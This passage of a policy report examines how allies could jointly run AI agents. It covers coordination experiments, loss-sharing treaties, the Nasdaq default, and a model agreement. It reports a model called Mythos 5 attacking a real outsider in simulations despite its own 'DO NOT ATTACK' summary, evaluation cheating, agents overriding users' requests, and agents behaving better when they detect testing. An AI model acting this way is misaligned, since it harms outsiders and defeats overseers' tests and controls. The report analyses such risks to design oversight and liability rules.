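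In another setting, personal assistants placed a shared food order or booking, and one user had made a specific request. At least one agent overrode the request in 65 to 77 per cent of runs. The agent placing the order often had not read the request, so an override did not necessarily show disregard for a partner. Other agents had almost always sent the request, but it was in the text the ordering agent was working from in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases.

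Paliskara and colleagues then reran the failed cases. When the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73 per cent of Opus 5's failed runs succeeded, compared with 46 per cent when they were rerun without changes. When one lead agent had sole control of the final order, only 47 per cent succeeded. A lead did help with the computing budget, where nobody was setting priorities, but could not fix a problem caused by unread messages. Partners therefore need to know why their agents failed before they appoint someone to take charge.

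In a simulated clinic, separate Opus 5 agents did worse when they could message each other. With only shared notes and the calendar, they found timely appointments for urgent patients and rebooked the patients they displaced in 81 per cent of cases. This fell to 70 per cent when they could also send messages. Clear booking instructions raised the figure to 95 per cent, above the 84 per cent that a single agent achieved without those instructions.

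### Short games and long partnerships

Most of these experiments were too short for a lasting relationship to develop. The apology study recorded one move after each apology, and Chen's agents played 11 games. In the quantity game, the agents knew which round would be the last, and cooperation weakened as it approached. One agent raised its quantity from 3.75 to 4.5 in round 9, and in the final round an agent played its selfish best response. Allies seldom know when their relationship will end, so they have a stronger reason to keep cooperating than these agents did.

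They can also investigate a failure together, repair the system and suspend only the activity that went wrong, none of which the games allowed. But a long relationship gives an insincere partner time to earn trust before exploiting it. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show how agents would cope with a partner that behaved well for years and then defected when it mattered most.

Chen's results apply to particular versions of each model, and those versions differed in whom they treated as suspect and for how long. If an ally replaces its agent during the partnership, the new one may respond quite differently to an old failure, even if it receives the same records. Partners could use Chen's method to test each new version with a scripted teammate before relying on it, since this requires only access to the model and modest computing power.

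## Agreements that divide the cost of a partner's error

In the apology experiments, agents decided after a failure how much of their partner's loss to cover. Governments and firms often settle this in advance, so that an error doesn't start an argument about money. NATO has had such an agreement for visiting forces since 1951, and the partners in the International Space Station have had one since 1998. Clearing houses also set such terms for the traders who use them. These arrangements weren't designed for AI, but they all deal with errors that a partner neither intended nor could rule out.

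### Claims between NATO allies

Article VIII of the *Status of Forces Agreement* (Government of Canada, 1951) determines who pays when one NATO member's forces cause damage while operating in another's territory by arrangement. It sets different rules for damage to the allies' own forces and damage to civilians.

NATO allies waive claims against each other for damage to their military property if a member of the other ally's forces caused it while on duty for NATO. They also waive claims for damage by a military vehicle, ship or aircraft if either it or the damaged property was in use for NATO. No government can claim for the death or injury of its own service members on duty. For example, if a British army lorry crushes a German radar during a NATO exercise, Germany pays to replace it.

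If the lorry damages property belonging to a civilian or private company, the owner claims compensation from the German government, as if a German lorry had done it. Germany decides the claim under its own law, pays it, and bills Britain for 75 per cent. If Britain does not reply within two months, its silence counts as acceptance of the split under the treaty. The shares change when more than one state is responsible, as these figures for a claim of one million euros show.

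| Responsible for the damage | First visiting state pays | Second visiting state pays | Host pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| One visiting state | €750,000 | – | €250,000 |
| One visiting state and the host | €500,000 | – | €500,000 |
| Two visiting states | €400,000 | €400,000 | €200,000 |
| Two visiting states and the host | €333,333 | €333,333 | €333,333 |

The same equal shares apply when several armed forces were involved and nobody can tell which caused the damage. This rule would be useful after a collision between two countries' automated systems whose records do not show which one erred.

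Under this formula, a host that was partly responsible pays half, whether its share of the blame was 10 per cent or 60, so the most the two governments can dispute in this example is €250,000. The treaty gives no reason for charging a blameless host a quarter. One effect is that the host, which sets the amount of compensation, has some incentive to keep it down because it pays part of the compensation itself.

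The visiting state still pays most of the cost when it harms civilians, which limits moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when others bear part of the cost of one's mistakes. This limit is much weaker between armed forces. A state whose missile battery destroys an ally's jet owes nothing for the jet. Its main financial incentive to take care is that its own aircraft are exposed to the ally's mistakes, and a state that sends many missile batteries and few aircraft has less of this incentive.

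Compensation also resolves only part of a dispute. In February 1998 an American military jet on a low-level training flight cut the wires of a cable car near Cavalese in Italy, killing 20 people. An Italian judge refused to try the American servicemen because the treaty gave the United States the first right to prosecute. An American court martial acquitted the pilot, although the Marines later dismissed him and the navigator for destroying a videotape. When Congress failed to approve a compensation fund, Italy awarded nearly $2 million for each victim, and the United States was liable for 75 per cent of the total, or almost $30 million. The treaty helped get the families paid, but it also moved the trial to a court that many Italians had little reason to trust. According to *The Incident at Cavalese and Strategic Compensation*, the treaty's drafters had foreseen that visiting forces would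 injure civilians and that slow or unsatisfactory settlement could disrupt allied defence.

The treaty covers only some incidents between allies. It normally applies only in members' home territories, which excludes the Tornado and the F-15Es lost around Kuwait. It does not cover a drone that strays in from Ukraine, because no one arranged for the drone to be there. In a war that triggers NATO's defence commitments, the rules for civilian claims no longer apply to war damage, though automated weapons would probably make most of their errors in such a war.

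### Whether a machine can be on official duty

The treaty mostly works for autonomous drones even though a drone has no duties in the legal sense. The military waiver covers damage from the use of an aircraft, whether a person or a machine was flying it. The rules for civilian claims cover acts on official duty and any other "act, omission or occurrence" for which a visiting force is legally responsible. *International Agreement Claims*, an older American regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations, states that the host country's law determines this responsibility and that such claims often involve local employees for whom the force is responsible as employer. A German court would therefore ask whether German law makes an army responsible for its machines, which is much easier to answer than whether a machine was on duty.

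The military waiver fits an AI agent on a shared computer network less well. Because the agent is not a vehicle, ship or aircraft, the waiver would apply only if a member or employee of the force had caused the damage in the course of duty. An officer who started the agent under orders probably meets that condition. If the agent then did something the officer had forbidden, the injured ally could argue that no one had caused the damage in the course of duty. For civilian claims, the treaty has a current or former senior judge from the host country arbitrate disputes over official duty, and the judge's decision is final.

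A bigger gap is that the treaty defines a force as personnel in another member's territory. If staff at a base in Texas run an agent that wipes a German company's records, the damage is in Germany, but there may be no visiting force responsible for it. The two governments would then have to negotiate without the treaty's formula for dividing the cost.

### The space station's cross-waiver

In a cross-waiver, each party gives up certain claims for damage against the others. The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states agreed to one in 1998 as partners in the International Space Station. Article 16 of their agreement, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, publishes as *Cross-Waiver of Liability*, waives claims for almost all damage that one partner's station activities do to another's, including lost revenue and indirect losses. The waiver applies only if both the thing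 that caused the damage and the thing damaged were involved in station work.

Suppose faulty software makes a Japanese supply ship hit a European laboratory and do €80 million of damage. Europe pays for the repair, because the waiver bars it from claiming from Japan. It cannot claim from the company that wrote the software either, because each partner must make its contractors and customers accept the waiver, and they must make their own contractors do the same. Without that requirement, Europe could sue the software company, which might then try to recover the money from others, and the partners would be back in court.

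The waiver has five exceptions. It does not cover claims by injured people or the families of the dead, claims by a partner harmed by wilful misconduct, intellectual property claims, or claims for damage that results from a partner's failure to bind its contractors to the waiver. It also does not cover claims between a partner and its own contractors, so in the example, Japan could still sue the software company over the damage to its own ship, if their contract allowed it.

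The waiver lets partners begin repairs without first establishing fault. It should also make engineers more candid, since the other partners can't claim damages from their government if they admit a mistake. Poland and Ukraine had no such protection after Przewodów, where an admission could have led to a claim for reparations.

The waiver creates a larger moral hazard than the NATO rules do, because a partner pays only for its own losses when it causes damage through ordinary carelessness, however serious. Those losses can be large on a space station, where everyone's equipment and crew depend on the same structure. The waiver works best when each partner has a lot to lose from an accident, and it would work badly if one member supplied the risky software and the others supplied everything it could damage. The partners accepted this risk to encourage participation, which the article gives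 as the waiver's purpose. According to the Code of Federal Regulations, NASA also uses cross-waivers for science and exploration missions that involve a launch but are unrelated to the station.

### Wilful misconduct by software

Article 16 does not define wilful misconduct. Lawyers usually look for a person who meant to do wrong or who knew that harm was likely and went ahead. If they looked only at people, the waiver would cover nearly anything an AI agent did on its own initiative, however deliberate it appeared. If they instead attributed the agent's apparent intentions to its owner, the owner could lose the waiver over an act it had neither ordered nor foreseen.

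The Mythos 5 case shows how much depends on the choice. In simulations, the model kept attacking despite ample evidence that the target was a real outsider. A human contractor who did the same would have trouble calling it an accident. But the staff of the British institute who ran the original test did not want the attack. They had earlier discovered cheating in their evaluations, which supports a charge of carelessness, and the station's waiver forgives carelessness.

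The first reading fits Article 16 better, because the partners agreed to interpret the waiver broadly. But it would be hard on the injured partner if the system overstepped repeatedly. A workable compromise would be to treat a first overstep as an accident, and a later one as wilful if the owner had learned of the specific fault and kept running the same system with the same access. This would give the owner a financial reason to pause the system and the injured partner a reason to report the fault promptly.

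Two of the exceptions would matter more for AI partners than they have for a space station. If an agent copies a partner's code or confidential model, the partner may have an intellectual property claim, so the waiver might not cover one of the more likely errors. A waiver between Anthropic and the British institute could have ruled out claims between them over the clean-up, but it could not have bound the maintainer, who had not agreed to it.

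### The default of Einar Aas

A clearing house acts as the buyer to each seller and the seller to each buyer in every trade it handles, so if one trader cannot pay, the other still gets its money. To cover that risk, it collects margin, a deposit that depends on each trader's positions, and requires its members to pay into a default fund.

Einar Aas was a Norwegian who traded electricity for himself and was a member of Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden. He had bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would move closer together. On 10 September 2018 the gap between them widened by €5.56. The previous largest daily change since 2011 had been €1.60. Nasdaq Clearing had set his margin to cover a change of about €4, according to its *Further information regarding Member Default* (2018). Nasdaq Clearing demanded more money that day, Aas could not pay in full, and it declared him in default at 8:20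 the next morning.

Four other members bid for contracts to offset his positions. This left a loss of €114 million beyond his collateral, according to the Bank for International Settlements' *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018). The clearing house's rules fixed the order in which sources of money would be used to cover it.

| Source of money, in order | Available | Used |
|---|---|---|
| Aas's own collateral | Not public | All of it |
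| Nasdaq Clearing's first layer of capital | €7 million | €7 million |
| Other members' commodity default fund | €166 million | €107 million |
| Nasdaq Clearing's second layer of capital | SEK 200 million (about €19 million) | None |
| Fund shared by all its markets, then further guarantees from members | Not needed | None |

Aas chose his own bet, but a rule-based model calculated his margin and contributed a good deal to the size of the loss. *Nasdaq auction failure ignites anti-clearing backlash* estimates his margin obligations at €60 million and reports that he held half of the outstanding contracts in the spread he was trading. If €60 million covered a €4 change in the spread, a change of €5.56 would have left only about €23 million unpaid. Most of the remaining €91 million presumably came from having to sell a huge position to very few buyers, although prices may also have moved further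 before the sale.

The model had not raised Aas's margin to account for the size of his position, and had halved it on the assumption that the two electricity prices would keep moving together. If the estimate is right and the discount applied to the whole position, full margin would have provided another €60 million, enough to cover more than half of the loss. Aas might also have made a smaller bet if he had had to post the full amount.

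### How the members and the regulator reacted

The members had to replace the money at once. Nasdaq Clearing demanded it on Thursday 13 September, and every member had paid by the following Monday. Trading continued throughout and the trades stood, whereas Knight Capital had asked to be released from its own trades. Members could pay first and raise complaints afterwards because they had agreed on the order in which they would bear losses, and had already handed over the money, before anyone knew who would fail.

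The members complained, though none seems to have disputed that the rules required them to pay. They objected that the clearing house had let one man build a position they could not see and would have to pay for. Chris Perkins of Citigroup said of the €107 million, "That's not defaulter pays", according to *Deconstructing a Default* (2018), from FIA, the futures industry's trade association. The energy company Fortum said it was very important that Nasdaq carry the responsibility, Business Standard reported. One member said it was giving notice to leave (*BIS slams Nasdaq Clearing for risk management failures*).

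The clearing house faced a moral hazard because it set the margin and earned fees from the trading but bore only 6 per cent of the loss beyond Aas's collateral. BIS noted that some observers think competition for business can influence how clearing houses set margins. *The Goldilocks problem* (McPartland and Lewis, 2017) adds that the effect of a clearing house's own stake depends on who owns it. Members who own their clearing house bear the loss either way, while an outside owner such as Nasdaq can gain from business whose risk falls mostly on others.

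A larger stake also has drawbacks. An executive at Eurex Clearing told the FIA conference that putting up 10 per cent of the default fund first would consume two years of the firm's profits. Terry Duffy, who ran the exchange company CME Group, thought that a very large stake would create its own moral hazard, because others could take risks knowing that the exchange would pay first. His worry is less convincing when the trader has posted enough margin, since the trader then loses money before the exchange does. Another clearing house, ICE Clear U.S., encourages members to bid for a failed member's positions by using the default fund shares of those who refuse before the shares of those who bid.

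Nasdaq Clearing raised its margins and, for 90 days, committed SEK 200 million of its own money to be used before the members' fund. In December, Nasdaq Clearing (2018) extended this commitment until further notice. A repeat of Aas's loss would then have cost the clearing house at least €19 million before other members paid anything. Aas agreed to liquidate his estate for the members' benefit, according to Nasdaq Clearing's *Update on Commodities Member Default* (2018), and the clearing house paid members about €20 million. The members' final loss was SEK 250–350 million, roughly a quarter of what they had first paid in.

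Finansinspektionen, Sweden's financial regulator, took more than two years to reach its decision. Its *Warning and administrative fine* (2021) found that Nasdaq Clearing required the same minimum capital from every member in a category, however large the member's positions, and checked that capital only once a year against published accounts. The regulator also objected to the clearing house's statements in September 2018 that it had "closed out" Aas's portfolio. Nasdaq Clearing had instead bought contracts that largely offset his, and it held both sets until June 2019. The formula had determined who paid, but members still relied on the clearing house to report the remaining risk honestly.

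In November 2018 Nasdaq Clearing discovered a software fault and reported it to the regulator, which opened a separate investigation. When a type of electricity certificate changed currency from euros to Swedish kronor in 2015, staff failed to configure the margin program to convert the values. They noticed only when the program produced obviously wrong results. On 26 November 2018 the clearing house was collecting about €50 million too little, and about €42 million of the shortfall concerned a single member. Two specialists were responsible for checking each other's work, but the firm had not put the procedure in writing. Finansinspektionen (2021) later clarified that it had not established any link between this fault and the losses from Aas's default.

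The regulator fined the clearing house SEK 300 million. A court reduced this to SEK 250 million, and in 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court declined to hear a further appeal, according to Finansinspektionen's *Nasdaq Clearing Aktiebolag receives a warning and an administrative fine*.

### Who would set a margin for software?

Partners could ask the owner of an AI system to deposit money before the system acts in systems they share. The owner should not set the amount, because it benefits from a low one, and the Nasdaq case suggests caution about letting anyone who earns fees from the activity set it. An independent evaluator could propose the amount, with a regulator or all the partners approving the method. The deposit should depend on what the AI system can do. A small company's agent that can send orders to an exchange poses more risk than a large company's agent that can only read prices,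 just as Aas posed more risk than a member with the same capital and a small position.

The calculation would be much harder than for electricity. Nasdaq Clearing had years of daily prices and still set the margin too low. An AI system may have no record of serious errors, and its next version may behave differently. Margin models also tend to cover a chosen share of outcomes, such as 99 per cent, and this works badly for rare accidents. If an agent has a 1 in 200 chance of causing a €1 million loss in a year and otherwise causes none, the deposit needed to cover 99 per cent of years is zero.

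A default fund can cover rare losses as long as they do not all happen together. Suppose 100 partners each run such an agent. If the errors are independent, a shared fund of €3 million would cover the losses in about 99.8 per cent of years. If all 100 agents are copies of one model with the same hidden fault, there might instead be a 1 in 200 chance that they all fail in the same year, for a loss of €100 million. The average annual loss is €500,000 in both cases, but the fund would cover only 3 per cent of the loss if all the agents failed together. Partners who choose a model that many others already use should therefore pay more, much as Aas should have paid extra for holding half the market.

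## Proposals for AI systems that allies and partners run together

Loss-sharing formulas determine who pays for an error, but allies who run AI systems together also need to agree on what the systems may do, whom to tell about a failure, and when to switch a faulty system back on. Scholars have proposed rules for most of these issues, though often with rivals in mind, and NATO's public rules cover much less.

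### Why AI makes alliances harder to run

Allies have always found it difficult to fight and make decisions together. In *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg argued that AI would make both harder.

He expected cost to contribute to the burden on joint operations. Richer allies would build AI systems that others could not afford, and would then complain about doing most of the work. Something similar happened in NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, when few members had enough precision-guided weapons. AI also needs a lot of raw data, which reveals more about a country's sensors than a finished intelligence report does. Allies store this data in incompatible formats and protect it unequally, so an enemy could corrupt the least protected data and mislead systems across the alliance.

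Joint decisions would suffer because AI speeds up fighting while governments still need time to consult. Allies also differ in how much they trust AI. In a 2018 survey that Lin-Greenberg cites, 13 per cent of people in Japan said they trusted it, compared with 25 per cent in the United States and 43 per cent in Turkey. An enemy could add to the mistrust with deepfakes (realistic fake recordings) of an allied leader threatening to abandon the alliance.

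He recommended formal agreements on data and permitted uses, common technical standards, and ways to compute with data while keeping it secret. He also wanted commanders to receive some authority in advance and to practise with AI in joint exercises.

### How the remedies have held up

Lin-Greenberg's model for a formal agreement was the 1946 signals intelligence pact between Britain and the United States, which required the partners to share raw intercepts without waiting for a request. Canada's experience suggests a different model. After its masking software failed, Canada replaced bulk sharing of metadata with checked queries. At Bad Aibling, a written agreement did little good while nobody checked the search terms against it.

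NATO has made progress on shared networks. In November, NATO (2026) published its first alliance-wide strategy for next-generation communication networks, partly to improve AI-based command. EconoTimes' *NATO Agency Chief Urges Faster Military Technology Adoption* reported that leaders had also agreed to set up a transatlantic "warfighting cloud". But Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on military transformation, said outdated security policies still limited the sharing of classified information, according to Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making NATO look weak, but the complaint matches the obstacle Lin-Greenberg described.

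Secret computation could let allies combine data without revealing it to each other. Suppose three allies have found 4, 7 and 2 enemy missile launchers and want the total. Each splits its number into three random parts, keeps one and sends one to each ally. The first might split 4 into 9, −8 and 3. Each ally then adds up the three parts it holds and announces the result. The three results add up to 13, but no ally learns another's count. The drawback is that corrupted data is harder to notice, because no ally can see whether another's count is wrong.

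The loss of the Tornado shows the risk of giving commanders authority in advance, since the Patriot crew already had authority to fire but too little time and information to use it well. Exercises help only if someone fixes the problems they reveal, and the IFF problems they had revealed before 2003 had not been fixed.

Russia strained relations between Ukraine and the Baltic states with jamming and ordinary propaganda, without needing deepfakes. Expertise also spread beyond the richest countries. In October 2026, NATO announced that its innovation accelerator, DIANA, had signed a memorandum with Ukraine on developing and testing technologies together (NATO, 2026). This fits Lin-Greenberg's prediction that skill with AI could give weaker states more influence.

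### An incidents agreement written for rivals

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They drew on a 1972 agreement that set rules for American and Soviet ships and aircraft meeting at sea. Their agreement would set similar rules for autonomous craft, provide for sharing information about deployments in disputed areas, and possibly create a hotline. In related proposals, states would mark craft to show how autonomous they are and keep them out of some areas.

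Rivals will not show each other their software, so the rules would concern behaviour that outsiders can see. Horowitz and Scharre preferred rules that no state could break without harming itself. For example, if every country's autonomous ships fire only when fired upon, no country has to shoot first out of fear.

Existing rules have gaps. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American drone over the Black Sea and collided with it. War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* noted that this would have violated the agreement on incidents at sea if the drone had carried a crew. But CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024) doubted that new rules would have stopped Russia, because such agreements are much better at preventing accidents than deliberate harassment. They are therefore a promising model for allies and partners, whose incidents with each other are usually accidents.

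Friends would need to change several of the provisions, as the following comparison suggests.

| Provision | Between rivals | Between partners |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of behaviour | Cover what outsiders can see | Can also cover software settings and instructions |
| Notice of deployment | For disputed areas | For any system that could reach the partner's territory, forces or networks |
| Hotline | Helps prevent retaliation | Also lets the partner protect people |
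| Visible marking | Shows how autonomous a craft is | Less useful than a working IFF |
| Promise to fire back | May deter an attack | Dangerous, because the attack may be a partner's mistake |
| Right to suspend the rules at any time | Makes it easier to join | Needs limits, because the partner relies on the rules |
| Access to records after an incident | Seldom acceptable | Essential |

An incident involving the German frigate Hessen shows why allies should not promise to return fire against each other. The ship fired at an American drone by mistake, and a drone programmed to return fire could have killed German sailors.

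The proposal has advanced slowly. *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, describes a $100,000 grant to CNAS to explore the proposal, and a workshop where one participant thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than on all previous days combined. In 2024 CNAS recommended that the United States begin by making its own declaration, coordinated with like-minded countries.

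### When is a state responsible for its AI's mistake?

A state that breaches an international obligation normally owes reparation under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. The articles do not specify how careful a state must be before using force in what it mistakenly believes is self-defence.

One reading of the UN Charter makes the state responsible for any such mistake, because the Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Another reading, which the United States suggested after one of its warships shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, excuses some honest mistakes. Several other governments seemed to agree with the United States. Legal scholar Marko Milanovic has tentatively concluded that the law might excuse an honest and objectively reasonable mistake in an on-the-spot defensive reaction. The law of armed conflict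 applies a similar test to commanders who choose targets.

A reasonable state would at least use good training data for an AI system, test the system in realistic conditions and review whether the weapon is lawful. It might also have to demand very high reliability, hire people to try to hack the system, and run it against another country's AI. If governments think being reasonable doesn't require these extra checks, they could adopt a stricter "abundance of caution" standard.

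Three hypothetical accidents involving armed underwater drones show how the standards differ. In one, State A's drones mistake two passing warships for attackers and sink them. Under the reasonableness standard, A may not have broken the law if it can show that it tested the drones properly, though it might still owe compensation. A would probably fail to meet the stricter standard, because thorough checks should have revealed the fault.

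In another scenario, State B corrupts the training data, and State A's drones attack a cruise ship and a naval base belonging to State C. If B did this before A tested the drones, A should probably have noticed. If B did it afterwards, A might plead force majeure, an unforeseen or irresistible event beyond its control, but that defence fails if A contributed to the event or assumed the risk. B is also likely to be responsible if it could foresee the attack.

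In the last case, A's drones use sonar to examine B's drones, which respond by jamming the sonar. A's drones treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots, and B's drones then sink A's drones. Every drone followed its training, but both states could have foreseen such an encounter, so neither has a strong excuse.

The sabotage case resembles Russia's jamming of Ukrainian drones, although Ukraine was not using force against the Baltic states in self-defence. If an owner knows that interference is likely, its claim that it could not have foreseen it becomes weaker with each incident. Partners could reduce disputes over foreseeability by agreeing beforehand which tests count as reasonable care.

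### What NATO's rules require

NATO's revised AI strategy of 2024 builds on six principles its members endorsed in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Its goals include shared testing facilities and AI systems that work together across the alliance. The public summary encourages allies to exchange information and good practice but does not require them to tell each other about incidents or failed tests. Classified or bilateral rules may require this.

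NATO's Data and AI Review Board, with a nominee from each member, develops tools for applying the principles. According to NATO, the people running its own AI projects periodically assess themselves, while member states decide whether to use the tools. Member states own most allied weapons, so their voluntary use of the tools matters more than NATO's self-assessments.

The board began work on a certification standard in February 2023 and expected to finish that year, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023). Progress has been slow on at least one principle, bias mitigation. McDermid, in an article for the NATO Association of Canada, notes that NATO still has no overarching standard for monitoring it in military AI.

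### From declared limits to resumption

Partners can declare limits and still choose incompatible ones. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a 2025 report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues had two AI models decide how to make way for an emergency vehicle. Without special training, the pair failed in 2 of 40 simulations. After the researchers trained one model to move right, following American rules, and the other to move left, following Indian rules, the pair failed in 31 of 40. The researchers built the conflict into the training, so the result is little guide to how often real systems will clash. But it shows that two systems can fail together even when each follows its own rules, which is a good reason to test them together.

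A declared limit also needs enforcement. Mythos 5 sometimes attacked in simulations even after its summary said "DO NOT ATTACK". Blocking the connection at the network level does not depend on the model's cooperation. Hammond and colleagues suggest forcing systems to pause when their behaviour crosses a threshold, returning them to an earlier strategy, and limiting how often they update. They also discuss identifiers for agents and tools for undoing agents' actions. A pause can be dangerous if it switches off an ally's defences during an attack, so partners should agree on what takes over.

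The deadline for notice should depend on how quickly the harm can spread. A drone flying at 200 kilometres an hour covers the distance from the Russian border to Rēzekne in about 15 minutes, so a one-hour deadline would be too long. CNAS's 2024 report recommends a signal for craft that are out of control, though a spoofed drone may not detect that it is off course. When damage has already happened, as with the false tip to the Philadelphia police, a short early warning is more useful than a full explanation two months later.

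Joint investigation depends on records that neither side can secretly change. Hammond and colleagues want companies and AI safety institutes to share information about security weaknesses and coordinate their response to incidents. They also note that liability may be unclear when several agents cause harm. Under joint and several liability, an injured outsider could claim the whole loss from any responsible party, and the partners would then divide it among themselves.

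Partial suspension needs a trigger that separates bad luck from a lasting fault. Suppose partners suspend a function whenever two errors occur within 30 days. A system that makes two random errors a year would trigger a suspension about once every three years. If a system makes 20 errors a year, each error would have an 81 per cent chance of being followed by another within 30 days. Counting only similar errors would reduce false alarms.

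Testing a system before partners resume using it rules out common failures more easily than rare ones. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, partners need about 3,000 independent tests without a failure. That result holds only if the tests resemble real use, and an AI agent may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Partners can allow for this uncertainty by restoring the system's powers gradually.

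### Objections and replies

Secrecy is the hardest obstacle. In arms control, openness can prove that a state is keeping its promises but also reveal weaknesses that the other side could exploit, a trade-off described by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (quoted in Lamberth and Scharre, 2023). Allies have less to fear from each other, but they still spy on each other, and a third country may steal what they share. They could let a small team with security clearances examine sealed records and share only its conclusions. The team would still have to earn trust, and some records may be too sensitive even for the team to see.

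CNAS's 2021 report raises the related objection that better testing helps a rival build weapons that work. Helping an ally do so is usually a benefit, but details of a fault could reach a common enemy before the owner can fix it. The owner can therefore warn partners what might happen and how to stay safe without revealing the technical cause.

Joint tests and approvals cause delays that commanders may object to, but mostly before a crisis, when delay does less harm. Partners can put urgent updates into use immediately while limiting what the system is allowed to do. A complete exemption for emergencies would be harder to justify, because people are especially likely to skip tests under pressure.

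Unequal power between partners is harder to deal with. Canada was unwilling to penalise partners whose intelligence it needed, and a small ally may hesitate to suspend an American system. Automatic triggers help because the weaker partner does not have to accuse anyone. The stronger partner can still threaten to leave, so the weaker one also needs a way to manage without the system for a while.

### An illustrative agreement between two partners

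The following outline is an illustration, and no government has proposed it. A and B are invented allies. A runs an AI agent that protects B's air-defence network by disconnecting computers that hackers may have entered.

1. **Permitted actions.** The agent may read network logs and disconnect up to five computers an hour. It may not read messages, control weapons or act on any other network.
2. **Enforcement.** B's own equipment, which the agent cannot change, blocks anything beyond these limits. Either partner can stop the agent at once, and B's staff then take over.
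3. **Changes.** Each partner gives 14 days' notice of changes to the agent or the network, and both test the result together. A may install an urgent fix immediately, but a person must approve each disconnection until the tests are complete.
4. **Notice.** Whoever detects an overstep warns the other's duty officer within 15 minutes and says what happened, whether it is continuing and what needs protection. A first account of the cause follows within 72 hours. The partners also warn any outsider at risk.
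5. **Records.** Both partners keep identical sealed logs for two years.
6. **Investigation.** Two cleared investigators from each side examine the logs and report within 60 days. If they disagree, they publish both views to the two governments.
7. **Partial suspension.** The agent loses the power to disconnect computers after any injury, any action on another network, or two similar oversteps within 30 days. It continues to monitor the network and alert staff.
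8. **Resumption.** A repairs the fault, and the agent must handle a replay of the incident and a set of new cases correctly. For the next 90 days, B's staff approve each disconnection. If nobody can find the cause, this approval remains compulsory.
9. **Costs.** The partners waive claims against each other for ordinary errors, but not for damage from a reported fault that the owner knowingly left in use. They compensate civilians under a formula agreed in advance.
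10. **Review and exit.** The partners review the limits every year. Either may leave with 90 days' notice, and B may remove the agent from its network at any time.

Suppose the agent mistakes a routine software update for an attack. It disconnects five computers and tries to disconnect a sixth, but B's equipment blocks the attempt. B warns A within 15 minutes. The agent keeps its powers because this is its first overstep. Twelve days later another update sets off the same reaction, so the agent automatically loses the power to disconnect computers, and B's staff take over that job.

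The investigators find that B had changed how it installs updates without giving notice, and that A had never tested the agent on such updates. B starts giving notice of these changes, and A retrains the agent. Once the agent correctly handles the replayed updates and the new cases, it may disconnect computers again, but B's staff must approve each disconnection for the first 90 days.
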